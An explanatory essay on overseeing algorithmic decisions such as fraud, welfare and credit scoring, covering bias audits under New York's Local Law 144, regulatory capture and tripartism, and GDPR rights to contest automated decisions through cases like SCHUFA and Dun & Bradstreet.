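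Green also sees a basic difficulty in asking staff to catch the mistakes of a model that the government bought because it predicts better than they do. If they miss a mistake, they get the blame. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green held the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detectives, since they had chosen to use the technology.

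The best-known evidence that workers can reduce a model's racial disparities comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. They see a model's score predicting whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. In 2022, researchers calculated that if the county had followed the scores alone in cases where workers had a choice, it would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Workers using the model investigated 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9 points.

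The county then sent the researchers better data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* and found gaps of 17.9 and 7.1 points, so the main result held up. However, the model alone had been more accurate than the workers in the first analysis and was slightly less accurate in the second, so the researchers no longer drew a conclusion about which was more accurate.

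The new data also make the workers' achievement look more modest. Before the county introduced the model, workers investigated 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children, a gap of 7.8 points. Other things may have changed over those years, but the workers seem mainly to have kept the model from widening this gap, without narrowing it much. This is a real benefit of human oversight, but a county without the model wouldn't have needed it.

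A later randomised trial in another American county gives stronger evidence that people and models can work well together. In *Better Together?* (2025, revised February 2026), Grimon and Mills let teams of about five child protection workers see a risk score for some families but not others, in a sample of 4,681. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 21% lower in the group with the scores, even though the teams didn't investigate a larger share of families overall. Workers didn't simply follow the scores. They also investigated fewer of the Black children whom the model rated as low-risk, although Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

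The trial tested whether a model helps people decide, not whether people can oversee a model. Legal and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the model decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have done. They conclude that workers with the score probably did better than the score would have alone. The trial was also part of a research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who developed the tool with colleagues.

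Even so, the trial is hard to reconcile with a blanket claim that human oversight doesn't work. Green allowed that better design might help, and the design here was good. The workers knew what went into the score and had facts that the model lacked. They also discussed each family as a group before anyone visited.

Calder's arrangement has almost none of this. One investigator works alone, and the city has already withheld Teresa's payment by the time he opens her file. He can clear her, but she will still have gone weeks without money. He also sees only the 1,000 applications that the model flags each year, so he can't learn that it wrongly flags single parents about four times as often as other people. Calder could spare some people the delay by having a small team decide whether to open an investigation, but somebody would still have to examine the model as a whole.

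Green proposes that the agency justify the algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This would in effect give a veto to the public at large rather than to the people the algorithm scores.

### When the deployer audits itself

An internal audit can find disparities that Calder's investigator can't, because the city's analysts would compare groups across the full records. They would report to the head of the benefits office, who could change the threshold that week but could also shelve the report. If the analysts found that the model disadvantaged single parents, Teresa might never hear of it.

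Since 2009, Catalonia's prison service has used a system called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend or break the terms of their leave, and the estimates inform parole decisions. Russo Botero and Scott cite evidence that the authorities reviewed and updated the system internally at least twice, and report that the authorities commissioned an outside audit in 2023. Independent researchers found that RisCanvi rated too many prisoners as high-risk, but this finding is tentative because they tested only limited samples of its results. There is clearer evidence that for years prisoners received no information about the assessment or its consequences, so they could not tell the reviewers what it had got wrong.

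### When the employer pays the auditor

New York City tried to bring in outsiders with Local Law 144, in force since July 2023. The law applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates that they use the tool. The employer chooses and pays the auditor.

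The central figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 80 of the men (40%) and 64 of the women (32%). The impact ratio for women is 32 divided by 40, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, although it isn't proof. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. It would require an employer whose tool scored 0.4 to publish the figure, but not to stop using the tool. The employer might still face a case under other discrimination laws.

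For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audit reports and candidate notices on the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker would. The students searched in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers confirmed audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. They drew the sample from a pool of mostly firms that recruit students, including Cornell University graduates, plus some employers they already knew had published audits. The results are therefore weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

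Wright and colleagues found no audit for about 95% of the employers, but an outsider can't tell whether those employers owed one and therefore broke the law. They call this result "null compliance". The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two companies could run identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use is covered, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said the law didn't apply to them.

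The audits that employers published looked reassuring. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. However, some auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the fine for not publishing, which is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Liability can therefore discourage deployers from publishing audits, or from doing them at all, even though it should also make them careful.

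In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered a larger collection, and the results looked worse. Of the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This contradicts the smaller collection less than it seems to, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios and counts toward the 53% if any one of them is below 0.8.

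The data behind the audits were often poor, and 83% of the audits were missing the race or sex of some applicants. If another 50 people had applied for the job above without stating their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the success rate for women would fall to 64 out of 250 and the impact ratio to 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues used this kind of worst-case calculation and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, though they grant that the assumption is extreme. The share was 28% if the missing applicants resembled the others. About one report in six used test data rather than records of real applicants, and in some cases the auditor had filled in the applicants' scores with random numbers.

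*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 17 people working under the law, found that employers and software vendors were often reluctant to share data with auditors. Most employers lease their tools, so they don't hold the code or the training data, and the law puts no duty on the vendor. That weakens the argument that deployers should do the checking because they have the best access. The interviewees also disagreed about who counts as an independent auditor. The law requires that an auditor have no financial stake in the employer, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to please the client.

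The city was supposed to make sure employers complied. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years and called the enforcement ineffective. The city's consumer and worker protection agency had found one problem when it checked the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had not consulted the city's technology office. The agency has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including asking some employers to demonstrate their tools.

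New York has a similar weakness in overseeing the AI that its own agencies use. In August, City & State (2026) reported on another review by the comptroller, which noted that the city relies on agencies to report their own AI tools. The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools, which is useful but doesn't show whether agencies left any out.

Job applicants could in principle fill some of these gaps, since they see the tools in use. But Local Law 144 gives them no right to sue, so an applicant who suspects a problem with a tool can only complain. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone helpline with questions about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible agency.

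## How does an oversight body come to serve those it oversees?

The New York agency found one problem where the comptroller's staff found at least 17. The agency may have lacked the skill to look properly, and it may also have gone easy on employers. Training would help with a lack of skill, but it would do little about leniency towards employers, which would be capture.

### Why the regulated often win

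The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of capture in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there. He argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and benefits most from it. His main example was the American quota on imported oil, which raised the country's petroleum bill by $5 billion or more a year. An informed public would have voted the quota down, but people vote for representatives who decide hundreds of matters, and few voters gain enough from any one of them to study it. The oil companies had a great deal to gain and could offer a political party votes and money. An essay in ProMarket (2021) traces this reasoning to Mancur Olson, from whom Stigler took the idea that compact groups organise more successfully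 than scattered ones.

The same arithmetic applies in Calder. Suppose a proposed rule would make the software company retest its model every year. The tests would cost the company $2 million and save each of 10,000 applicants $300 in late fees and lost time. The rule is worth having, since the applicants together would gain $3 million. But the company would gladly spend $500,000 on lobbying to stop it, while Teresa would spend at most $300 to support it and would be better off if somebody else paid.

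Stigler had some striking evidence from the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to lorries. Texas and Louisiana limited a lorry to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 if it served only one. His statistics on which occupations won licensing laws were much weaker, and over half of the results within occupations were not significant. He also thought it useless to preach to captured commissioners, and said reformers would have to change the commission's political support and reward its members for something other than their services to the industry.

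### Telling capture from ordinary failure

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture too readily. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected it to side increasingly with the railways as it aged. The letter shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted capture, though historians have often cited it as proof that capture occurred.

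Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to give an account of the public interest that others could refute, and to show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. They must also show that the industry intended the shift and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. The New York figures don't meet this standard, because they show poor enforcement without showing that employers caused it.

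That test is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real cases of capture. It suits a historian better than a city designing a claimants' panel, because the city can guard against capture before anyone has proved it.

They also distinguish weak capture, under which the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation, from strong capture, under which the public would do better to scrap the arrangement or replace it completely. A weakly captured panel may therefore be worth keeping and repairing. Olney's letter suggests how an oversight body might become worse than none. He valued the commission because it satisfied the demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing. A claimants' panel that approved whatever Calder put before it could help the city in the same way.

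Stigler worried mostly about firms using regulation to keep out competitors. AI oversight is more exposed to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced.

### Six routes to capture

A deployer can influence its overseer in at least six ways. The signs in the table are reasons to investigate, but each can have an innocent explanation.

| Route | How it works | A sign to look for |
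|---|---|---|
| Choice of members | The deployer appoints people who are unlikely to object | Critics leave early or don't get a second term |
| Money | The overseer's income depends on pleasing the deployer | Results cluster just inside the limit, and outside checks disagree |
| Control of information | The overseer sees only what the deployer hands over | Every finding rests on the deployer's own figures |
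| Control of the agenda | The deployer decides what the overseer may examine, and when | Subjects' main complaints never come up, or come up after the contract is signed |
| Personal dependence or reward | Individual overseers hope for a favour or fear a loss | Overseers take jobs with the deployer, or soften after a favour or threat |
| Exhaustion | The deployer outlasts people with less time and money | Seats stay empty and recommendations go unanswered |

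The best evidence concerns the first two routes and comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, much as New York employers choose and pay their bias auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher.

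According to 3ie, an organisation that evaluates development programmes, the researchers then tried a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. In 233 of the plants, the organisers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent agencies re-check some of their reports. In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

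So Stigler was right that changing the reward can change how an overseer behaves. But the experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked at the same time, so the overall comparison can't show how much each change mattered. Pollution auditors can also compare a measurement with a legal limit, while fairness auditors may first have to argue about which groups to compare.

Control of information and control of the agenda are easy to confuse. Calder might give its panel every record the panel requests on the model's error rates and still forbid it to discuss whether the city needs a model. Carpenter and Moss describe how two US banking regulators ruled, in the 1990s and early 2000s, that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. After those rulings, the states could not apply their mortgage laws to these banks, however much they knew about the loans.

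Personal rewards need not be bribes. Stigler guessed that so many politicians are lawyers because any company can send work to a congressman's law firm. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in several industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, took a senior job with a regulated company. They call capture plausible in that case but unproven. The Volkswagen and Siemens affairs in Germany showed that employee representatives can be tempted too. Fear can also influence overseers. For example, if Teresa joined Calder's panel, she would be criticising the office that pays her rent.

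An overseer may also give way without any reward or threat, because conflict is unpleasant. In one study, some nursing home inspectors had left the industry for government partly to have fewer worries, and people with that motive are unlikely to seek conflict.

When oversight drags on, the side that can wait longer has the advantage. A firm that negotiates over a rule delays the cost of complying and may also win concessions. Volunteers on a panel attend in their free time, while the officials they meet attend as part of their jobs. Campaigners often settle for a new law and discover ten years later that nobody has enforced it.

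### The game between a firm and its regulator

Removing every friendly contact between overseer and overseen could keep the overseer from serving those it oversees, but it would also do harm. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explained why in an article, *Tripartism* (1991), and a book, *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They start from a game devised by the political scientist John Scholz, in which a regulator wants a factory to remove sulphur from its smoke. The factory can comply or evade. The regulator can be flexible, overlooking technical breaches if the factory finds a cheaper way to cut pollution, or it can enforce every rule strictly.

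| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons removed, firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed, firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed, firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed, firm pays $3 million |

If the firm and the regulator meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading, whatever the regulator does, and the regulator removes 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the firm does. So they end up in the bottom right-hand cell, although both would prefer the top left. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each follow their own interest and both do worse than if they had cooperated.

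The regulator and the firm can avoid this outcome if they deal with each other repeatedly. The regulator can be flexible until the firm evades, then strict until it complies again. Evading saves the firm $1 million in the first year but costs it an extra $1 million in every later year of strict enforcement. If the firm expects to deal with the same regulator for long enough, it does better to comply.

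But the conditions that make cooperation possible also make capture easier. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found that agencies cooperated more with firms when they oversaw few firms in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back, and hired many inspectors from that industry. An inspector who returns every year has time to build trust with a manager, but also to find out whether the manager would pay for a favour. Agencies can rotate their inspectors to prevent this, but then inspectors don't stay long enough to build the trust that cooperation requires.

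Ayres and Braithwaite model capture as a regulator giving weight to the firm's costs as well as to the public benefit. Suppose removing 25 tons of sulphur is worth $1 million to the public, and punishing an evading firm removes another 25 tons but costs the firm another $2 million. A regulator who values each dollar of the firm's costs at more than 50 cents of public benefit will no longer want to punish, so the firm can evade every year.

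Some sympathy for the firm is useful, though. A regulator who ignores its costs may demand expensive equipment from a factory that has already cut its pollution by other means. Ayres and Braithwaite call the sympathy that prevents this "efficient capture". On Scholz's figures, it is hard to get this sympathy without also getting leniency toward cheats. The unfair demand and action against a cheat each gain 25 tons and cost the firm $2 million, so a regulator gives up both at the same point. Ayres and Braithwaite hope that professional disapproval can produce one without the other, if colleagues look down on inspectors who harass cooperative firms and also on those who excuse cheats.

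### Bringing in a third party

Their main proposal is tripartism, in which a public interest group takes part in regulation alongside the firm and the regulator. The group might be a trade union, an environmental organisation or a residents' council. The group and all its members get the same information as the regulator. The group also joins negotiations between the firm and the regulator, and has the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute.

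These rights work together. Suppose the factory evades and a captured regulator stays flexible, so the factory pays only $1 million. The group can see this in the records and take the factory to court. If it wins, the factory pays $3 million, more than the $2 million that complying would have cost, so capturing the regulator no longer saves it money. The group needs the information to know when to sue, and it needs standing because otherwise it could only complain to the regulator that had let the factory off.

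Ayres and Braithwaite's argument for tripartism supports giving the people an AI system scores a right to audit it, backed by a power to enforce the rules, but not a veto. They designed tripartism for applying rules that a legislature has already settled, and a group that wants to overturn a bargain between firm and regulator has to persuade a judge. They also describe their case as "purely theoretical".

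### Two auditors and one fault

A hypothetical case shows how much a second overseer might add. A bank can gain $2 million by hiding a fault in its loan model, but will pay a $10 million fine if anyone exposes it. An official auditor has a 50% chance of examining the model. Because the auditor has close ties to the bank, it has only a 20% chance of reporting what it finds. The chance of exposure is therefore 10%, which makes the expected fine $1 million, less than the bank gains by hiding the fault.

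Loan applicants could also choose an independent auditor. It has little money, so its probability of examining the model is only 0.2, but it reports what it finds with probability 0.9, giving it a 0.18 chance of exposing the fault. The fault stays hidden only if both auditors fail, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.738. The chance of exposure is therefore 0.262 and the expected fine is $2.62 million, so hiding the fault is no longer profitable. Both auditors are needed, since the applicants' auditor alone would produce an expected fine of only $1.8 million.

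Reforming the official auditor would achieve more. If changes like those in Gujarat raised its probability of reporting from 0.2 to 0.9, the auditor would expose the fault with probability 0.45, and the expected fine would be $4.5 million. An auditor chosen by subjects is most valuable where nobody can or will reform the official one.

The calculation also assumes that the auditors fail independently. If both work from files the bank selects, and the bank withholds every file that reveals the fault, the expected fine is zero. If there is an even chance that the selected files reveal the fault, the probability of exposure halves to 0.131 and the expected fine falls to $1.31 million, which makes hiding the fault profitable again. More auditors might not help, because they would all read the same files. If the chance that those files reveal the fault is below 0.2, no number of honest auditors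 could raise the expected fine to $2 million.

So the second auditor needs its own access to the full records, or evidence from another source. Ayres and Braithwaite similarly suggest that nursing home inspectors rely more on residents than on medical records that the home controls.

### Who watches the representatives?

The bank could also capture the applicants' auditor. With that auditor silent, hiding the fault is worth $1 million to the bank, the $2 million gain minus the $1 million expected fine. If silence costs $300,000, the bank profits by buying it. But if five separate groups each appointed such an auditor, the bank would have to silence all five, because any one of them would make hiding the fault unprofitable. That would cost $1.5 million, more than the $1 million the bank would gain from hiding it. The cost of capture rises with the number of overseers while the reward stays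 the same, and some activists will refuse any payment.

Five groups would also make negotiations slow and quarrelsome. Ayres and Braithwaite generally prefer a single group that its members or rivals can replace, an idea they borrow from market economics. A lone seller may keep its prices down if a competitor could easily move in, and a lone representative may stay honest for the same reason. If the only safeguard were another overseer watching the representatives, that overseer would need watching too, and so on.

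Members need information to replace a representative, so every member must be able to see what the representative saw, even though most will never look. One of *Tripartism*'s two authors had headed a federation of Australian consumer groups, where few people read the reports that representatives brought back from government committees, but enough did to cause an occasional sacking. In a note, *Tripartism* mentions two ways of choosing which group gets the seat. Political parties could name their choices in election platforms, or citizens could receive vouchers to give to the group they trust.

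Either method would be harder to run for benefit claimants than for a union. Teresa may find more work and stop claiming within a year, just as she has learned enough to judge her representative. The people who stay longest on the panel may be those who make a career of it. Ayres and Braithwaite note that activists sometimes use a group to get into politics.

Honest representatives can still pursue narrow interests. Carpenter and Moss say that unions and activists, too, can turn regulation away from the public interest. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Australian car workers' unions, which joined manufacturers in securing tariffs at car buyers' expense. A claimants' group might likewise look after lone parents but neglect pensioners.

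Other groups may prefer fighting to winning, since a public battle can bring in members and donations. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that excluding groups encourages them to fight. A group that can't see a firm's records can't tell whether the firm is complying or cheating, so its safest course is to attack. The evidence is thin. Scholz found that workplace safety enforcement was less effective in American states where workers complained more, but bad enforcement may have caused the complaints.

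Oversight bodies seem to be too weak more often than too zealous. In an American programme that let joint committees of managers and workers handle workplace safety, the committees settled most problems quickly and by agreement. But when a serious dispute arose, managers sometimes announced the decision and the workers gave way. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that legal rights are not enough and that the state should pay for the weaker side's lawyers and technical advisers. In Calder, the state also deploys the AI system. If the city paid the panel's advisers from its own budget, it could cut their funding after a critical report, so the money would have to come from a pool that the city doesn't control.

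## What can one person contest under data protection law?

Rights that each person holds separately don't depend on a panel that the deployer appoints and funds. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, relies heavily on such rights. People can ask an organisation what data it holds on them. When software makes an important decision about them, they can sometimes demand an explanation, ask for a person to review the decision, or object that software should not have decided alone.

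### A refused loan

Suppose again that Calder is in the EU, and that Teresa, still waiting for her first payment, applies online for a €600 loan. The bank buys her credit score from an agency, which starts everyone at 700 points and makes deductions. Teresa ends up with 560. The bank's software rejects anyone below 600, so she gets a refusal within a minute.

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives her a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The preamble's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application, so the bank needs an exception.

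Under Article 22(2), the bank may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with Teresa, if she has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects her interests. The bank would probably say that it was necessary for the contract. Teresa could reply that a clerk could have read her application just as well, so the software was convenient but not necessary.

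Even if the bank wins that argument, Article 22(3) entitles her to give her side, contest the decision and have a member of staff step in. The same safeguards apply if she consented. If a statute authorises the decision, however, she gets whatever safeguards that statute contains. This matters for Calder's fraud model because a city is more likely to rely on a statute than on a contract.

Article 22(1) is the closest that data protection law comes to giving one person a veto. Unless an exception applies, a bank may not leave the decision to software, however accurate. But Teresa can only stop the bank from deciding her own case without a human. The bank could hire a clerk to make the decision, keep the same score and refuse her again.

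### When the score is the decision

Credit agencies could once say that they only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions, while banks could say that they hadn't calculated the score and couldn't explain it. A German applicant ran into this problem after a lender refused credit based on a score from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated the score and to erase data, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. SCHUFA kept the weights secret. An administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

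In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person (quoted by the law firm Arthur Cox). According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22. The court was worried that people would otherwise be left unprotected, because the agency would not have to explain the score and the bank using it would be unable to. It also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition, which companies must obey even if nobody complains.

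Heuking's *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023) explains that the German court still had to decide whether German law gave SCHUFA a valid exception. The CJEU also set no figure for how strongly a lender must draw on a score. A clerk who refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with scores below 600 is surely drawing strongly on the score, but that would be much harder to say of a clerk who approves 40 of every 100.

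Teresa can also use the judgment as a legal answer to Calder's claim that its investigator makes the decision. If he withholds the first payment from everyone who scores above 70 before reading anything else, the score arguably determines that the payment is withheld. She would have to persuade a court that a delay of a few weeks affects her significantly, which shouldn't be difficult because she owes rent.

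### The €10 phone contract

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The case that settled the matter began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy.

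In the case behind the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain how it had assessed the customer. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told her that it weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally, which the court considered far too little information. The ruling became final, but the agency sent her nothing more. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, so she sued again.

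The second court noticed that the agency's information showed her to have very good credit standing, although the agency's actual assessment had lost her a €10 contract. The court appointed an expert, who thought she needed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what the agency told her.

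In February 2025 the CJEU held that she had a genuine right to an explanation. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and to contest the result. It doesn't have to disclose the algorithm. The court considered that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

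Teresa's credit agency might therefore tell her that it took off 40 points for each of her two moves and 60 for her irregular income. She would learn that she would have passed 600 with either a single address, which would have given her 640, or a regular income, which would have given her 620. She would also know to dispute the moves, which were only stays with her sister. If the agency corrected its record, her score would rise to 640.

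A company that wants to withhold information because it is a trade secret or someone else's personal data must now show it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision under which trade secrets generally defeated access requests. The law firm CMS, in *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025), thinks some companies may stop claiming secrecy, since doing so could mean disclosing the secret to a regulator. On the day of the judgment, the privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint against a Swedish bank that had cited trade secrets in refusing to explain a mortgage rate.

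### A pyrrhic victory?

The subtitle of the article *Dun & Bradstreet* calls the judgment a pyrrhic victory for people who want to contest AI decisions. The article argues that the court made it harder for people to assess a system independently by excluding in-depth technical information and creating a burdensome procedure for balancing interests.

The court's approach to technical detail has some merit when a person is contesting a single decision. Teresa is better off with a plain statement that she lost 80 points because of her addresses than with a formula she can't read, but she has no way of knowing whether the statement is true.

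Suppose the agency really takes off 55 points for each move and 30 for irregular income. That also comes to 140, so her score is still 560 and nothing in her own file reveals the error. The error matters to her because, with a regular income, she would have scored only 590 and the bank would still have refused her. Another applicant's file could reveal the error. Someone with one move and an irregular income would score 600 if the explanation were correct, but 615 under the real deductions.

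The Vienna expert's list of other people's scores would have made this kind of check possible. Under the CJEU's ruling, a judge or regulator sees that information first and may decide not to pass it on to the customer. Either could do the check with enough time and skill, but the customer can't insist on doing it. So the critics are right about auditing, even though the judgment does help people contest decisions.

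They are also right about the burden, since few people would fight for more than five years over a contract worth €120 a year. The customer had a final judgment in her favour in 2019. More than five years later, the CJEU sent her case back to Vienna with an explanation of what the agency owed her.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

Several drivers have used the GDPR against the apps they work for. Turki (2026) recounts their cases in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, drawing on a study by the European Trade Union Institute. Six Uber drivers asked the company for their data and for information on how its systems handled matching, pricing and ratings. Other drivers made similar demands of Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified data and to give meaningful information about certain automated decisions.

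In a related case, four drivers lost their Uber accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. The court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human involvement in three of the four cases. Nobody had heard those drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

This test gives courts a practical way to recognise a nominal reviewer. It also puts the burden of proof on the company, which is essential because a driver can't see what happens in Uber's offices. The test is less useful when a reviewer has the file and the authority but, through automation bias, almost always agrees with the software. The company could then truthfully say that the reviewer was free to disagree.

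After the drivers won, Uber failed to comply fully with the appeal court's orders. Later in 2023, a Dutch court ordered it to pay more than half a million euros in penalties.

### Pooling the answers

One driver's records can show a fall in that driver's pay, but not whether the app has changed how it pays everyone. Worker Info Exchange, a British non-profit founded by the former Uber driver James Farrar, tries to solve this by requesting data on behalf of drivers who authorise it, then combining the replies so that analysts can compare drivers over time. By the end of 2021 it had sent more than 500 requests to companies including Uber, Deliveroo and Amazon Flex.

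Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford later worked with drivers and organisers to analyse 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers. They found that after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, pay fell, Uber's share of fares rose and drivers spent more time waiting for jobs. Drivers who volunteer their data may not be typical, and other conditions may also have changed. But the trip records came from Uber, so the company cannot easily dismiss them as anecdotes.

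Access requests were designed for individuals, so an audit takes many of them. If 100 randomly chosen applicants pooled their files from Calder, about 20 would be single parents. The model would have wrongly flagged about four of those 20 and about four of the other 80, but with so few cases the difference might be due to chance. With 1,000 files, the figures would be about 40 of 200 and 40 of 800, which would be convincing.

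Real volunteers wouldn't be a random sample, either. People whose payments Calder had withheld would be more eager to join, so the pool would exaggerate how often the model flags people. Calder would also still prepare every reply, and if it left the risk score out of all 1,000, the score would be missing from the pool too.

### Decisions that involve a person

The GDPR's right to an explanation is clearest when software decides alone. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output, so adding a nominal human reviewer wouldn't remove the right it grants. A person who is significantly affected by such a decision, and believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 entitles them only to this explanation and doesn't oblige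 anyone to reconsider the decision.

It is less clear when people can start using the right in Article 86. The article is outside the chapter on high-risk systems that the EU postponed in July, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. However, the right exists only for high-risk systems, and a deployer could argue that it has no practical effect until the rules defining them apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. People may also not know they have anything to ask about until deployers have to tell them. The legislators' deal in May 2026 set fixed dates for that duty too, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. The CJEU may clarify what Article 86 requires, since a national court has referred questions about it, as CMS notes.

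### Britain changes the default

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, companies no longer need one of the three exceptions to let software make a significant decision. They still need a lawful reason to use the data, and stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

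A company must tell people about such a decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved, so having someone approve it without real review shouldn't be enough to avoid these safeguards.

If Teresa applied for her loan in Britain, she could still contest the refusal, but she couldn't argue that the bank should never have left the decision to software. She loses little if the bank could have relied on the contract exception anyway. The loss is greater for people dealing with companies that couldn't have met any of the exceptions. The change removes most of the limited veto in Article 22 and keeps the right to contest.

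### What the EU may change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR. The Commission estimates that the package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, have to agree on a text before the amendments can become law.

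The Commission wanted to turn Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. It also wanted to clarify that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. Governments objected to the first change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed its removal from an early Council text. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the presidency explained in April that its new draft kept the prohibition with limited exceptions, but the draft also kept the clarification about contracts.

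The clarification matters more to Teresa than the wording of the right. Her best argument against the bank was that a clerk could have handled her application. Under either version, that argument would no longer be enough to show that automation was unnecessary.

Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec of the trade union institute applied the Commission's proposal to the Uber cases. Turki reports their conclusion that, under it, Uber could more easily have argued that it needed automated fraud detection to carry out its contracts with drivers. That seems correct, but Uber might still have lost, because the safeguards in Article 22(3) apply to the contract exception and Uber had not heard the drivers' side.

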